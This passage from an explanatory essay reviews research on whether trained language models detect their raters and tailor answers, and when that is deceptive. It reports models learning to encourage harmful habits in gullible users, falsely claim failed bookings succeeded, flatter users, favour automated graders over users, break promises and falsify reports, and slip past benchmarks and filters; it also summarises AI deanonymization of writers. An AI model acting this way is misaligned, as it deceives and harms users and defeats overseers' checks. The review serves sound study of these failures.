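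The model's reported F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases. The first 5% of a user's history already contained most of the information about country and gender. The country inference may be less subtle than its score suggests, because a message in Portuguese points to Brazil regardless of its style or topic.

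The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to classify users who wrote about technical topics as men and users who wrote fluent English as American, so it classified half of the women as men and got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users. It didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A policy that tailored its answers to guesses like these would keep making the same mistakes about the same people.

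Even a correct guess about a trait may not reveal which answer someone prefers. Suppose half of the users are women, 60% of women favour answer A, and 60% of men favour answer B. A model that identifies gender correctly 76% of the time, and answers accordingly, would give users their preferred answer 55% of the time, which is too low to beat the balanced answer. Identifying gender correctly every time would raise that figure only to 60%.

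Evidence of a person's opinions is more useful. Zaman and Garimella also had search and video histories for 212 of the Indian users. ChatGPT conversations were particularly good at revealing voting preference, age and education. Party preference probably predicts someone's view of nuclear power better than gender does, and an explicit remark about the climate would be better still.

Llama inferred these traits because the researchers asked it to. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for similar inferences inside models that were themselves talking with the user. They built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, and others were stereotypically linked to a group. They then applied a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the models' internal activations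 (the numbers a model computes while processing text).

All three models drew on the stereotypes when users had said nothing about their background, particularly for gender and race. For some groups, they did so even after the user had stated a different identity. For example, Gemma 2 9B inferred that a man was a woman after he asked about clothing design. However, the researchers took each reading by inserting a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is", so the readings are good evidence that the information was available to the model, but weaker evidence that the model uses it when writing an ordinary answer.

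### Recognizing an individual

Language models could recognize some annotators by their writing before modern chatbots existed. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT to predict whether one of a dataset's five most productive annotators had written an example and, if so, which one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, each of the five had written more than a thousand questions, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 annotators, the scores were below 0.5.

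These annotators wrote text as well as supplying labels. A rater who only picks the better of two answers leaves no prose for a model to recognize.

Newer models can sometimes identify a writer from their prose without special training on that person's work. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts, including text from her school days. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150-word snippets were enough. Semafor's Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, although the model may have seen it in training. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), a much less prominent writer, repeated the test. Claude denied knowing anything about him but reliably named him from his prose, so a model's denial is poor evidence that it cannot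 recognize someone.

These were informal tests by people with published work. Semafor also reports that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names, a group that presumably includes most users and annotators.

AI agents that can search the web may identify more people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), agents correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, and about one in ten of the names they gave was wrong. They also identified nine of 33 scientists from interview transcripts, as far as the researchers could verify. The forum users had all linked their accounts to their professional profiles. The researchers removed these links before the test, but the users were probably still easier to find than people who take care to stay anonymous. The agents also searched the web, which a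 policy doesn't normally do when it answers a question about nuclear power.

A columnist's name might help a policy predict her judgment, because her opinions are published, but an unknown annotator's name would not. The policy could still predict a rater's judgment without knowing who the rater is, by detecting that a prompt resembles those of someone who rewarded short answers earlier in training.

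### What each training setting reveals

Even when a contractor judges the answer to a customer's question, the way a developer assigns work could provide a cue about the rater. If medical questions go to doctors and legal questions go to lawyers, the topic predicts the rater's profession. If each language has its own small team, the language of the prompt narrows the possibilities further.

Annotators who write their own prompts to the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, put their opinions and style into those prompts. Geva and colleagues' results make it plausible that a model could learn to recognize the most productive of these annotators. But the researchers trained BERT specifically to recognize people, whereas RLHF rewards recognition only when it helps the model produce answers that score better.

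Live users can provide the richest cues. A single question may contain an opinion, a long conversation adds habits and circumstances, and a stored profile can carry all of this into the next conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) tested one method that put summaries of earlier conversations into the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and another that instead put a description based on the user's survey answers there. With such a profile, the model may not need to infer anything. If the profile records that Ana campaigns on climate change, the model has a strong cue about her likely judgment even when her question about nuclear plants contains no opinion.

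Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot's memory could allow one user's feedback to produce behaviour that appears only with that user's profile. They also consider giving each user a separate adapter, a small set of additional model weights, and expect this to worsen the problems with training on user feedback. Only Ana's feedback would shape her adapter, so a policy using it would not have to recognize her.

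A policy's inputs may differ between training and deployment. If a developer deletes stored profiles before training on users' clicks, the policy cannot learn from that data to link a profile to a preferred answer. It could still learn from opinions and habits that remain in the conversation.

### Telling a human from an automated grader

A policy might also benefit from distinguishing people from programs. Developers often use automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models for advice or essays. The type of task can therefore indicate what kind of judge to expect, even when the prompt has no information about the individual rater.

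In September 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, reported an experiment on whether this distinction affects a model's behaviour. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, a relatively small open model. In each pair, one prompt stated that a script would check the answer, and the other stated that a human would evaluate it. The researchers calculated the average difference in the model's activations between the two versions. They then used a technique called steering, adding this difference to the activations during other tasks to push the model towards "automated grader", or subtracting it to push towards "human grader".

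Steering towards a human grader made the model more willing to give a good answer when a flawed scoring rule would have rewarded a worse one. Steering towards an automated grader made it less honest on a test of common misconceptions, where it more often chose answers it had identified as false, sometimes reasoning that trivia tests tend to accept the popular answer. Steering towards a human grader also made the model more sycophantic on three tests. This last result comes closest to showing that the model tailors its answers to the grader, but the researchers list it among early findings that could easily be wrong.

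The prompts also differed in the grading criterion. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged it more broadly. A commenter on the post separated the effects of grader and criterion by writing prompts for all four combinations of grader (machine or human) and criterion (correctness or overall quality). The model's tendency to exploit flawed scoring rules depended on the grader, but its willingness to kill someone or leak documents in simulated scenarios depended more on the criterion. The results for those scenarios were reliable only with weak steering, because at higher strength even a random change to the activations moved the rates by more than 40 percentage points.

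The experiment is stronger evidence that a grader cue can change a model's behaviour than that the model can detect such a cue, because the researchers put the cue directly into Qwen's activations. Qwen didn't have to infer from a task who would grade it. The researchers report that preliminary tests using only reworded prompts pointed in the same direction, but they have tested only one model.

Their best guess is that Qwen rarely reasons about its grader, and that training has instead taught it different habits for different kinds of task. If so, a model could respond to a rater cue without forming an explicit belief about who is judging, and its written reasoning might never mention the rater.

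## Whether trained models adapt their answers to the person judging

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models tend to confirm beliefs a user has stated. Sharma and colleagues saw this in five AI assistants. Models often changed a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Both papers offered some evidence that RLHF contributes to this tendency, but it is unclear how much of it models already pick up from internet text.

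A model can agree with Ana, who favours nuclear power, and with Ben, who opposes it, by learning just one rule, which is to agree with whatever view the prompt expresses. It is harder for the model to learn that some users will reward a bad answer and others won't, because it has to link information about a user to how that user rates.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether models learn this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked with these users, who rated the conversations. In most runs, the researchers then trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. The updated model started the next round.

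There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings between them:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
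| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The political setting is the closest to Ana and Ben's case. Its users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and the model had to infer their views from their questions. The model often agreed with users before training, and did so more often afterwards. A single rule of agreeing with everyone could produce this result.

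In the advice setting, a simulated user who took the risk had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model got higher ratings by changing the rater's state. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

### Learning which users to exploit

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Most real people who ask for help with an addiction probably would not, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Exploitable users rated encouragement highly, and the others rated sound advice highly. With each message, the model received a short profile of the user, covering details such as job, history and character traits. The exploitable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' profiles implied that they made their own decisions.

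When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the exploitable group got smaller.

The way the researchers selected conversations may help explain why so few users were enough. If they pooled all the conversations before selecting the best-rated sixteenth, exploitable users could have supplied almost a third of the selection, provided their ratings were high enough. A system that learned equally from every rating would give such a small group less weight.

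To illustrate the result, the researchers showed the trained model two users who described the same problem and whose profiles differed only in their character traits. The model gave harmful encouragement to the exploitable user but not to the other, so the difference must have come from the traits. The traits were an unusually obvious cue about the rater, but the researchers report that the model still learned to target exploitable users when the profiles did not describe them as gullible.

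The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% exploitable users to write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the profile. Training had not included any written reasoning, so the model had not learned these justifications directly. When they confronted the model about its tailoring, it tended to either refuse to continue or admit to it. Such an admission is weak evidence of how the model chose its answers, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced them.

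### What benchmarks and safeguards missed

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues and on a test of toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse than the original model. With 2% exploitable users, the differences disappeared, probably because benchmark questions don't include the kind of profile that triggers the harmful answers. Detecting the behaviour would require prompts like those used in training, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

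The researchers then mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting. It did improve benchmark scores, so the model appeared safer than it was with the users it had learned to exploit.

Their other safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that turned rejected conversations into examples to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

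Filtering failed in the booking and advice settings because the judge often did not recognize the harm. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognized most of the harm, so the model trained only on borderline conversations that had passed the filter. The model still learned to give plainly harmful answers.

The results don't seem to be limited to one model. Problematic behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

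### How much simulated users can show

No human rated any of these answers, which is an obvious objection to the result. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such models to real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also argue that the simulation does not have to be realistic for most people. If 2% of users are enough, the result matters as long as a small minority would reward harmful answers. They add that Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where RLHF-trained models misled human annotators about whether answers were correct.

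This reply makes it plausible that exploitable users exist, but it doesn't show that a model could identify them. A simulated user told to be gullible is likely to be gullible every time, whereas a real person like Dana might reward encouragement late at night and resent it in the morning. If such people are common, a profile predicts their ratings less well, so the model gains less from tailoring its answers. The study by Wen and colleagues doesn't show that a model could identify exploitable users either, because a model can mislead annotators in general without telling them apart.

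The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce targeted behaviour when the cue is clear and the ratings are consistent. They don't show how often this happens in products.

### What people's labels reward

The common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and models learn this preference from their labels. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked this explanation against three sets of human comparisons. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. A language model assessed each claim and scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

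HH-RLHF contains choices made by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public, who compare answers to their own questions. Community Alignment is the dataset from the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

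| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreeable answers only slightly more often. Many comparisons were ties, from about 40% in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

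Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well, since its margin is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. But in Chatbot Arena, the margin for invalid moral claims is the largest of those the researchers highlight. Voters there judge answers to their own questions, so they may be rewarding answers that take their side in a dispute. The datasets also differ in their instructions and candidate answers, which could explain the contrast just as well.

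These results qualify the claim that human feedback teaches flattery. Some of the preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers, because a good answer to a user who is right will agree with them. The rest depends on who is judging and what they have been asked to judge. Still, a reward model trained mostly on valid claims might learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

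A weak preference in the labels can also have a strong effect on the policy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that wins 59% of the time scores about 0.36 points higher than the alternative. A policy that maximizes its score will choose the agreeable answer whether it leads by 0.36 points or three, unless accuracy or the penalty for moving away from the starting point outweighs the lead. The Meta researchers did not train a model on these labels, so their data doesn't show how strong the effect would be.

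Researchers trained a small Llama model with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge's instructions emphasized either a value, such as supportiveness or empathy, or its opposite. Across 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, the model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions when the instructions emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. For 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions. Written instructions can therefore reward agreement even when their author wanted something else, though the effect here was modest.

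The April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew is the best-known case involving real users. OpenAI said that the new signal from users' clicks and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. A trial also suggested that users liked the new model, as one would expect if users reward agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote that stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that they increased it broadly.

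### When a profile or conversation prompts the adaptation

A model can also adapt its answers after training if its prompt contains information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement, each from the viewpoint of an invented person. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person.

Adding the matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The matching profile may also have supplied background that made a weak claim sound more reasonable,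 so part of the increase could come from misplaced trust in the claim.

Conversation history had a smaller effect. A long conversation with an invented person raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when a different person wrote the message. An equally long series of questions about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. The increase after another person's conversation can't be tailoring to the individual user. Personal conversation of any kind may make models more agreeable.

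The models also responded to signs that a user didn't want to be contradicted. When given no profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. In the human comparisons, the preference for agreeable answers was also stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Training on such labels would tend to produce this pattern, but the two kinds of message may differ in other ways.

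*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between 38 US students and a chatbot. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 messages each. Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice with a student's conversations, with a memory profile distilled from them, or with neither. The requests came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

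Estimated changes in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points, varied widely between models:

| Model | Rate without context | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

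GPT 5.1 did not become more agreeable when given a profile, though it was already sycophantic in 41% of cases. The profile came with instructions to personalize the answer, which may partly explain the large increases for other models. Unrelated text also raised the sycophancy rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish after many of the long conversations, and the researchers had to leave those cases out.

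Understanding a student's personality better did not make the models significantly more agreeable, so these increases are weak evidence of tailoring to the individual. The result for politics was clearer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed government policies on topics such as climate change and taxes, and the students rated how closely each answer matched their own views. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the answers matched the student's views more closely when the model had inferred those views accurately. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model understood a student's politics very accurately than when it had no idea of them. A model that knew Ana's politics might likewise propose policies closer to hers, even if she hadn't asked for them.

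Memory can also make models less likely to correct a user's factual mistakes. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that contained errors related to a user's profile and scored how well the models resisted those errors, with 100 meaning complete resistance. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with four different memory systems. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the memory systems must have caused the drop.

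### Separating what training taught from what the prompt brought out

These studies of finished models show that a cue affects the answer, but not where the model acquired that response. Training on ratings may have taught it. The model might also have learned from ordinary text that people write differently for different readers, or it might simply be following an instruction to personalize. To isolate the contribution of training, a researcher has to measure the effect of the same cue before and after it:

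learned adaptation = effect of the cue after training − effect of the cue before training

Williams and colleagues come close to this comparison. Before training, their model gave almost no harmful answers in the therapy setting, so a user's profile could have made little difference then. After training, the profile determined whether the user received harmful encouragement. The 6.97 points in the Meta study measure only the effect after training, because the researchers did not test earlier versions of the 14 models.

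Even a before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that the model learned from the link between cues and labels. In the main runs by Williams and colleagues, exploitable users had different profiles and also gave different ratings. An experiment could shuffle the profiles between users during training while keeping every conversation and label the same. If a model trained this way treated both kinds of user alike, the link between profile and label would explain the original difference. Neither those main runs nor the three studies of finished models include this test.

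*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests this by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that an automated grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the difference in their code showed how far the model followed the grader's preference over the users'.

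The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made it more responsive to everyone's preferences.

In a test of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

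| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the formula above, training increased the effect of the belief by 62 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

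This is good evidence that a model can become more responsive to its grader during training. But the grader in the documents was a program with one fixed preference, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 could distinguish between individual people. The researchers also didn't vary the rewards in the original training run, so they can't say which one caused the change. Because the tested versions had no safety training, the finished product may behave differently.

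### Predicting the rater or following a habit

A model that adapts to a rater might be predicting what the rater wants, or it might be following a habit triggered by a cue, as the researchers who steered Qwen suspected of their model. Betley (2026) argues in *RL creates split personas* that such habits explain much of the bad behaviour that training produces. The post contains no new experiments and cites the study by Højmark and colleagues for evidence on deference to graders.

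Betley proposes that when training rewards a bad action in one setting, the model becomes slightly more likely to do it everywhere, and more likely still in similar settings. Training in other settings would then cancel most of the general change but leave part of the specific one. This would fit the results of Williams and colleagues. The 98% of users who rewarded sound advice would have stopped the model from encouraging harm in general, but it would have kept doing so with gullible users.

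Betley's example is a model that has learned to answer with a single token, a word or a fragment of one, whenever the prompt contains "banana". Such a model seems unlikely to imagine a grader who prefers these answers. However, habit alone does not easily explain the o3 results, because Højmark and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by changing only what it had read about the grader's preferences. Betley accepts that both accounts may be right and may describe different kinds of misbehaviour.

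The difference would show if Ana's preferences changed. Suppose her profile records that she campaigns on climate change and now gives high ratings only to balanced answers. A model that habitually gives climate campaigners the case for nuclear power would still give it to her, and she would rate it poorly. A model that predicted her ratings would switch to the balanced answer.

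## When adapting an answer to the rater is deceptive

A model can give two raters different answers without deceiving either of them, just as a doctor might explain an illness differently to a child and to a colleague. But if the doctor told one patient that a drug was safe and another that it was dangerous, because that was what each wanted to hear, the doctor would be deceiving at least one of them. Whether adapting an answer is deceptive depends on what it leads the rater to believe and on how we define deception.

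### Rival definitions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional view is that deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief that you know or think is false. You can do this with a true statement. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. He has been ill, but she went out with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, Mary has deceived him without lying.

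Philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be deceptive. Some count preventing a person from learning a truth as deception, while others reply that ignorance is different from a false belief. They also disagree about whether a person can deceive by accident. Many say that deception must be intentional, although a person can mislead by accident.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, quotes a definition that Ward and colleagues proposed for AI systems in 2023. The definition still requires intention but is slightly broader, because the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. Tarsney objects that researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and that a system that talks people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whether or not it has them.

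Tarsney's alternative depends only on how a statement affects the listener. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her belief further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would endorse under the same conditions. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that a new plant would lower energy bills, and would settle on 70% after studying the question. An answer that leaves her at 50% or 90% is deceptive, but one that leaves her at 75% is not. He prefers this standard to the truth because a system that aimed only at correct beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to stop people from overreacting.

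*AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition by connecting deception to reward. It measures how far a rater overestimates a result compared with its real worth by her own values. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference policy if it produces more overestimation on average and also looks better to the rater.

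For example, Ana might rate answer A, which makes the case for nuclear power, 8 out of 10, but only 5 if she knew what it left out. She rates the balanced answer 6, and would still rate it 6 if she knew everything. Showing her A is then deceptive inflation relative to showing her the balanced answer, because A looks better to her and she overestimates it by three points. If she would still rate A 8 when fully informed, there is no inflation.

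In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, explains that they deliberately left the system's internal reasoning out of the definition. It covers any system that learns by trial and error to win approval by making a person's beliefs worse. He also warns that whether a system counts as deceptive can depend on the choice of reference policy. A robot that stands still leaves a person less informed than one that reads her the phone book, but standing still is hardly deceptive. The paper therefore uses the policy that would be best for the person as its reference.

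In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) objects that definitions based on behaviour don't reliably separate deception from error. By Tarsney's standard, a textbook misprint is deceptive if it moves a reader's belief away from the one she would endorse. Thormann proposes looking for simplified versions of beliefs and desires inside AI systems, defined by how they guide behaviour. A chatbot trained to satisfy users might acquire the false "belief" that each user's ideas are brilliant. The traditional definition would class this chatbot as mistaken rather than deceptive, because it would be passing on what it "believed".

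Lang and colleagues' approach is the most useful of these for a question about training. It doesn't count a misprint that earns no approval as deception, and it doesn't require settling whether a model has intentions. Tarsney's standard is better for judging a single answer because it doesn't require a reference policy.

### Indifference to the truth

A speaker can also be at fault for not caring whether a claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her under the broader definition but not under the traditional one, which requires him to believe his claim is false.

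If the bridge happens to be safe, Gertrude's belief about it is true, so he hasn't deceived her about the bridge under either definition. But he would have told her the same thing if the bridge had been about to collapse.

A model that agrees with everyone has the same fault even when the person it agrees with is right. If Ana says that nuclear plants emit little carbon, the model correctly agrees, and she is no worse informed. But she shouldn't rely on it, because it would also have agreed if she had been wrong.

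Researchers can test for indifference by keeping the rater the same and changing the facts, for example in a report they give the model. An indifferent model's answer won't change, but a deceptive model's answer might change a great deal, because the model has to detect an awkward fact to avoid it.

### An argument that tailoring deceives

The case for calling tailoring deceptive can be set out in four steps:

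1. Ana and Ben get different answers because of who they are.
2. Each takes the answer as what the model would tell anyone.
3. So each forms a false belief, about the subject or about the model.
4. Training reinforced the answer because that belief wins approval.

The last step resembles Dung's definition of deception, which Thormann (2026) quotes in a conference presentation. By that definition, a system deceives if its behaviour causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve its goals.

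Many tailored answers are defensible because people leave much of what they want unsaid, and a good adviser uses what she knows about them to fill the gaps. When a climate campaigner asks whether to build nuclear plants, she may mainly want to know about emissions. One could therefore object to the first step that Ana and Ben didn't really ask the same question. But if both ask for an overall assessment of the evidence and still get opposite conclusions, their needs no longer explain the difference. A developer can check for this by keeping the question fixed and changing only the user's profile, as Williams and colleagues did with their two therapy users.

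The second step fails if Ana knows that the model adapts its answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". If the visitor understands this as a polite way of saying that she doesn't want to see him, the servant doesn't deceive him. Tarsney similarly observes that people expect a lawyer to sound confident about a client's innocence, and take that into account.

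However, Ana may know that a model adapts its tone without knowing that it adapts its conclusions. A notice that answers are "personalized" wouldn't tell her that the model told Ben the opposite. Tarsney also points out that people understand each other's motives far better than they understand AI systems, and that advertisements can manipulate people who recognize them as advertisements. Developers could find out what users assume by asking them what the model would have told someone with opposite views. Without such evidence, the second step is plausible but unproven, and it may become less plausible as people get used to personalized chatbots.

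Accurate statements can suggest something false, as Mary's did, so the accuracy of all the answers about nuclear power doesn't refute the third step. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that constantly reports crimes by one group, implying that the group commits an unusual number of them.

Ana can also be wrong about how much she can learn from the answer. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that the evidence favours building the plants. She assumes that the model would recommend building 80% of the time if the evidence favoured it, and 20% of the time if it didn't. When the model recommends building, she becomes 86% confident. But if the model recommends building to every climate campaigner, she learns nothing about the evidence from its answer and should have stayed at 60%. Even if she never consciously wondered what Ben would hear, her extra confidence makes sense only if the model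 might have given her a different answer.

The first of two objections to the fourth step is that a model can't deceive because it has no intentions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, a research agenda from 2025, accepts that AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions, but argues that they could still manipulate people without anyone intending it. The fourth step doesn't depend on the model's intentions, because it concerns which answers training reinforced and why.

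The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Ana may just like the conclusion, and might approve of the answer just as much if she knew about Ben's. Her false belief would then be a side effect. In the interview with Filan, Emmons discusses a person who somehow comes to believe that a robot has cleaned the house because it opened a refrigerator door. This mistake can lead training to find and reinforce door-opening only if it raises the person's ratings.

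A developer could apply the same reasoning to Ana by showing her Ben's answer and asking her to rate her own again. If her rating drops, her approval depended on not knowing how the answers differed. If it doesn't, the model didn't need to deceive her about the difference to get her approval. The argument therefore holds for only some tailored answers.

### How the definitions apply to particular answers

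| Answer | Possible false belief | Is it deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner gets simpler wording than an engineer | Usually none that matters to the question | No |
| A vegetarian gets a recipe without meat | None | No |
| Ana reads mostly about emissions, Ben mostly about waste | The missing points are unimportant | Depends on what they would think if fully informed |
| Ana and Ben get incompatible death tolls for one accident | At least one of the figures | Yes, for anyone given a false figure |
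| The model claims to share each person's opinion | The model holds that opinion | Yes |
| Someone who dislikes bad news gets advice that omits a serious risk | The plan is safe | Yes, if the advice seems complete |
| Everyone gets a vague answer that both sides read as agreement | The model is on their side | Yes, if the misreading wins approval |
| Dana gets opposite answers under two wordings | Each answer is the model's overall assessment | Usually, for at least one answer |

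Simpler wording always leaves something out, and no answer can correct every belief a person has, so Tarsney's definition applies to one question at a time. A beginner who learns that a reactor splits atoms to produce heat that boils water has a crude but sound idea of how it works. The simplification would be deceptive if it left her thinking that reactors cannot have accidents. The vegetarian recipe is an easier case, because a reader who saw the version with meat would have no reason to feel misled.

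Answers that emphasize different things are harder to judge. Suppose Ana is 70% confident that the country should build more nuclear plants and would be 90% confident after studying everything. An answer about emissions raises her confidence to 80%. Ben is 30% confident and would be 10% confident after the same study. An answer about waste lowers his confidence to 20%. Both have moved closer to the view they would endorse after studying everything, so by Tarsney's standard neither answer is deceptive about nuclear power, even though the answers moved Ana and Ben in opposite directions.

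If both raters would settle at 60% with better information, each answer moves its reader further from 60%, and both answers are deceptive. Whether the answers are deceptive therefore depends on whether the raters would still disagree with better information, and repeat labels don't measure that.

This defence doesn't work for the answers Dana gets. Suppose she is 50% confident each time she asks, and her considered view would be 65%. When her question mentions emissions, answer A raises her to 70%, which is closer to that view. When it mentions waste, answer B lowers her to 30%, which is further from it. Ana and Ben might each be better informed after reading opposite answers, but Dana starts from the same point both times, so at least one of two answers that push her in opposite directions must take her further from her considered view and mislead her.

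The wording could still change what Dana is asking. The answer to both "Would nuclear power cut emissions?" and "Would it create dangerous waste?" can be yes. A model may also change its answer because it is easily confused, rather than because training rewarded the change. Thormann wants a definition to exclude that kind of error.

Two different death tolls for the same event can both be accurate if one counts only people killed at the scene and the other includes estimated cancer deaths years later. Giving Ana the low count and Ben the high one without explaining the difference would still be deceptive.

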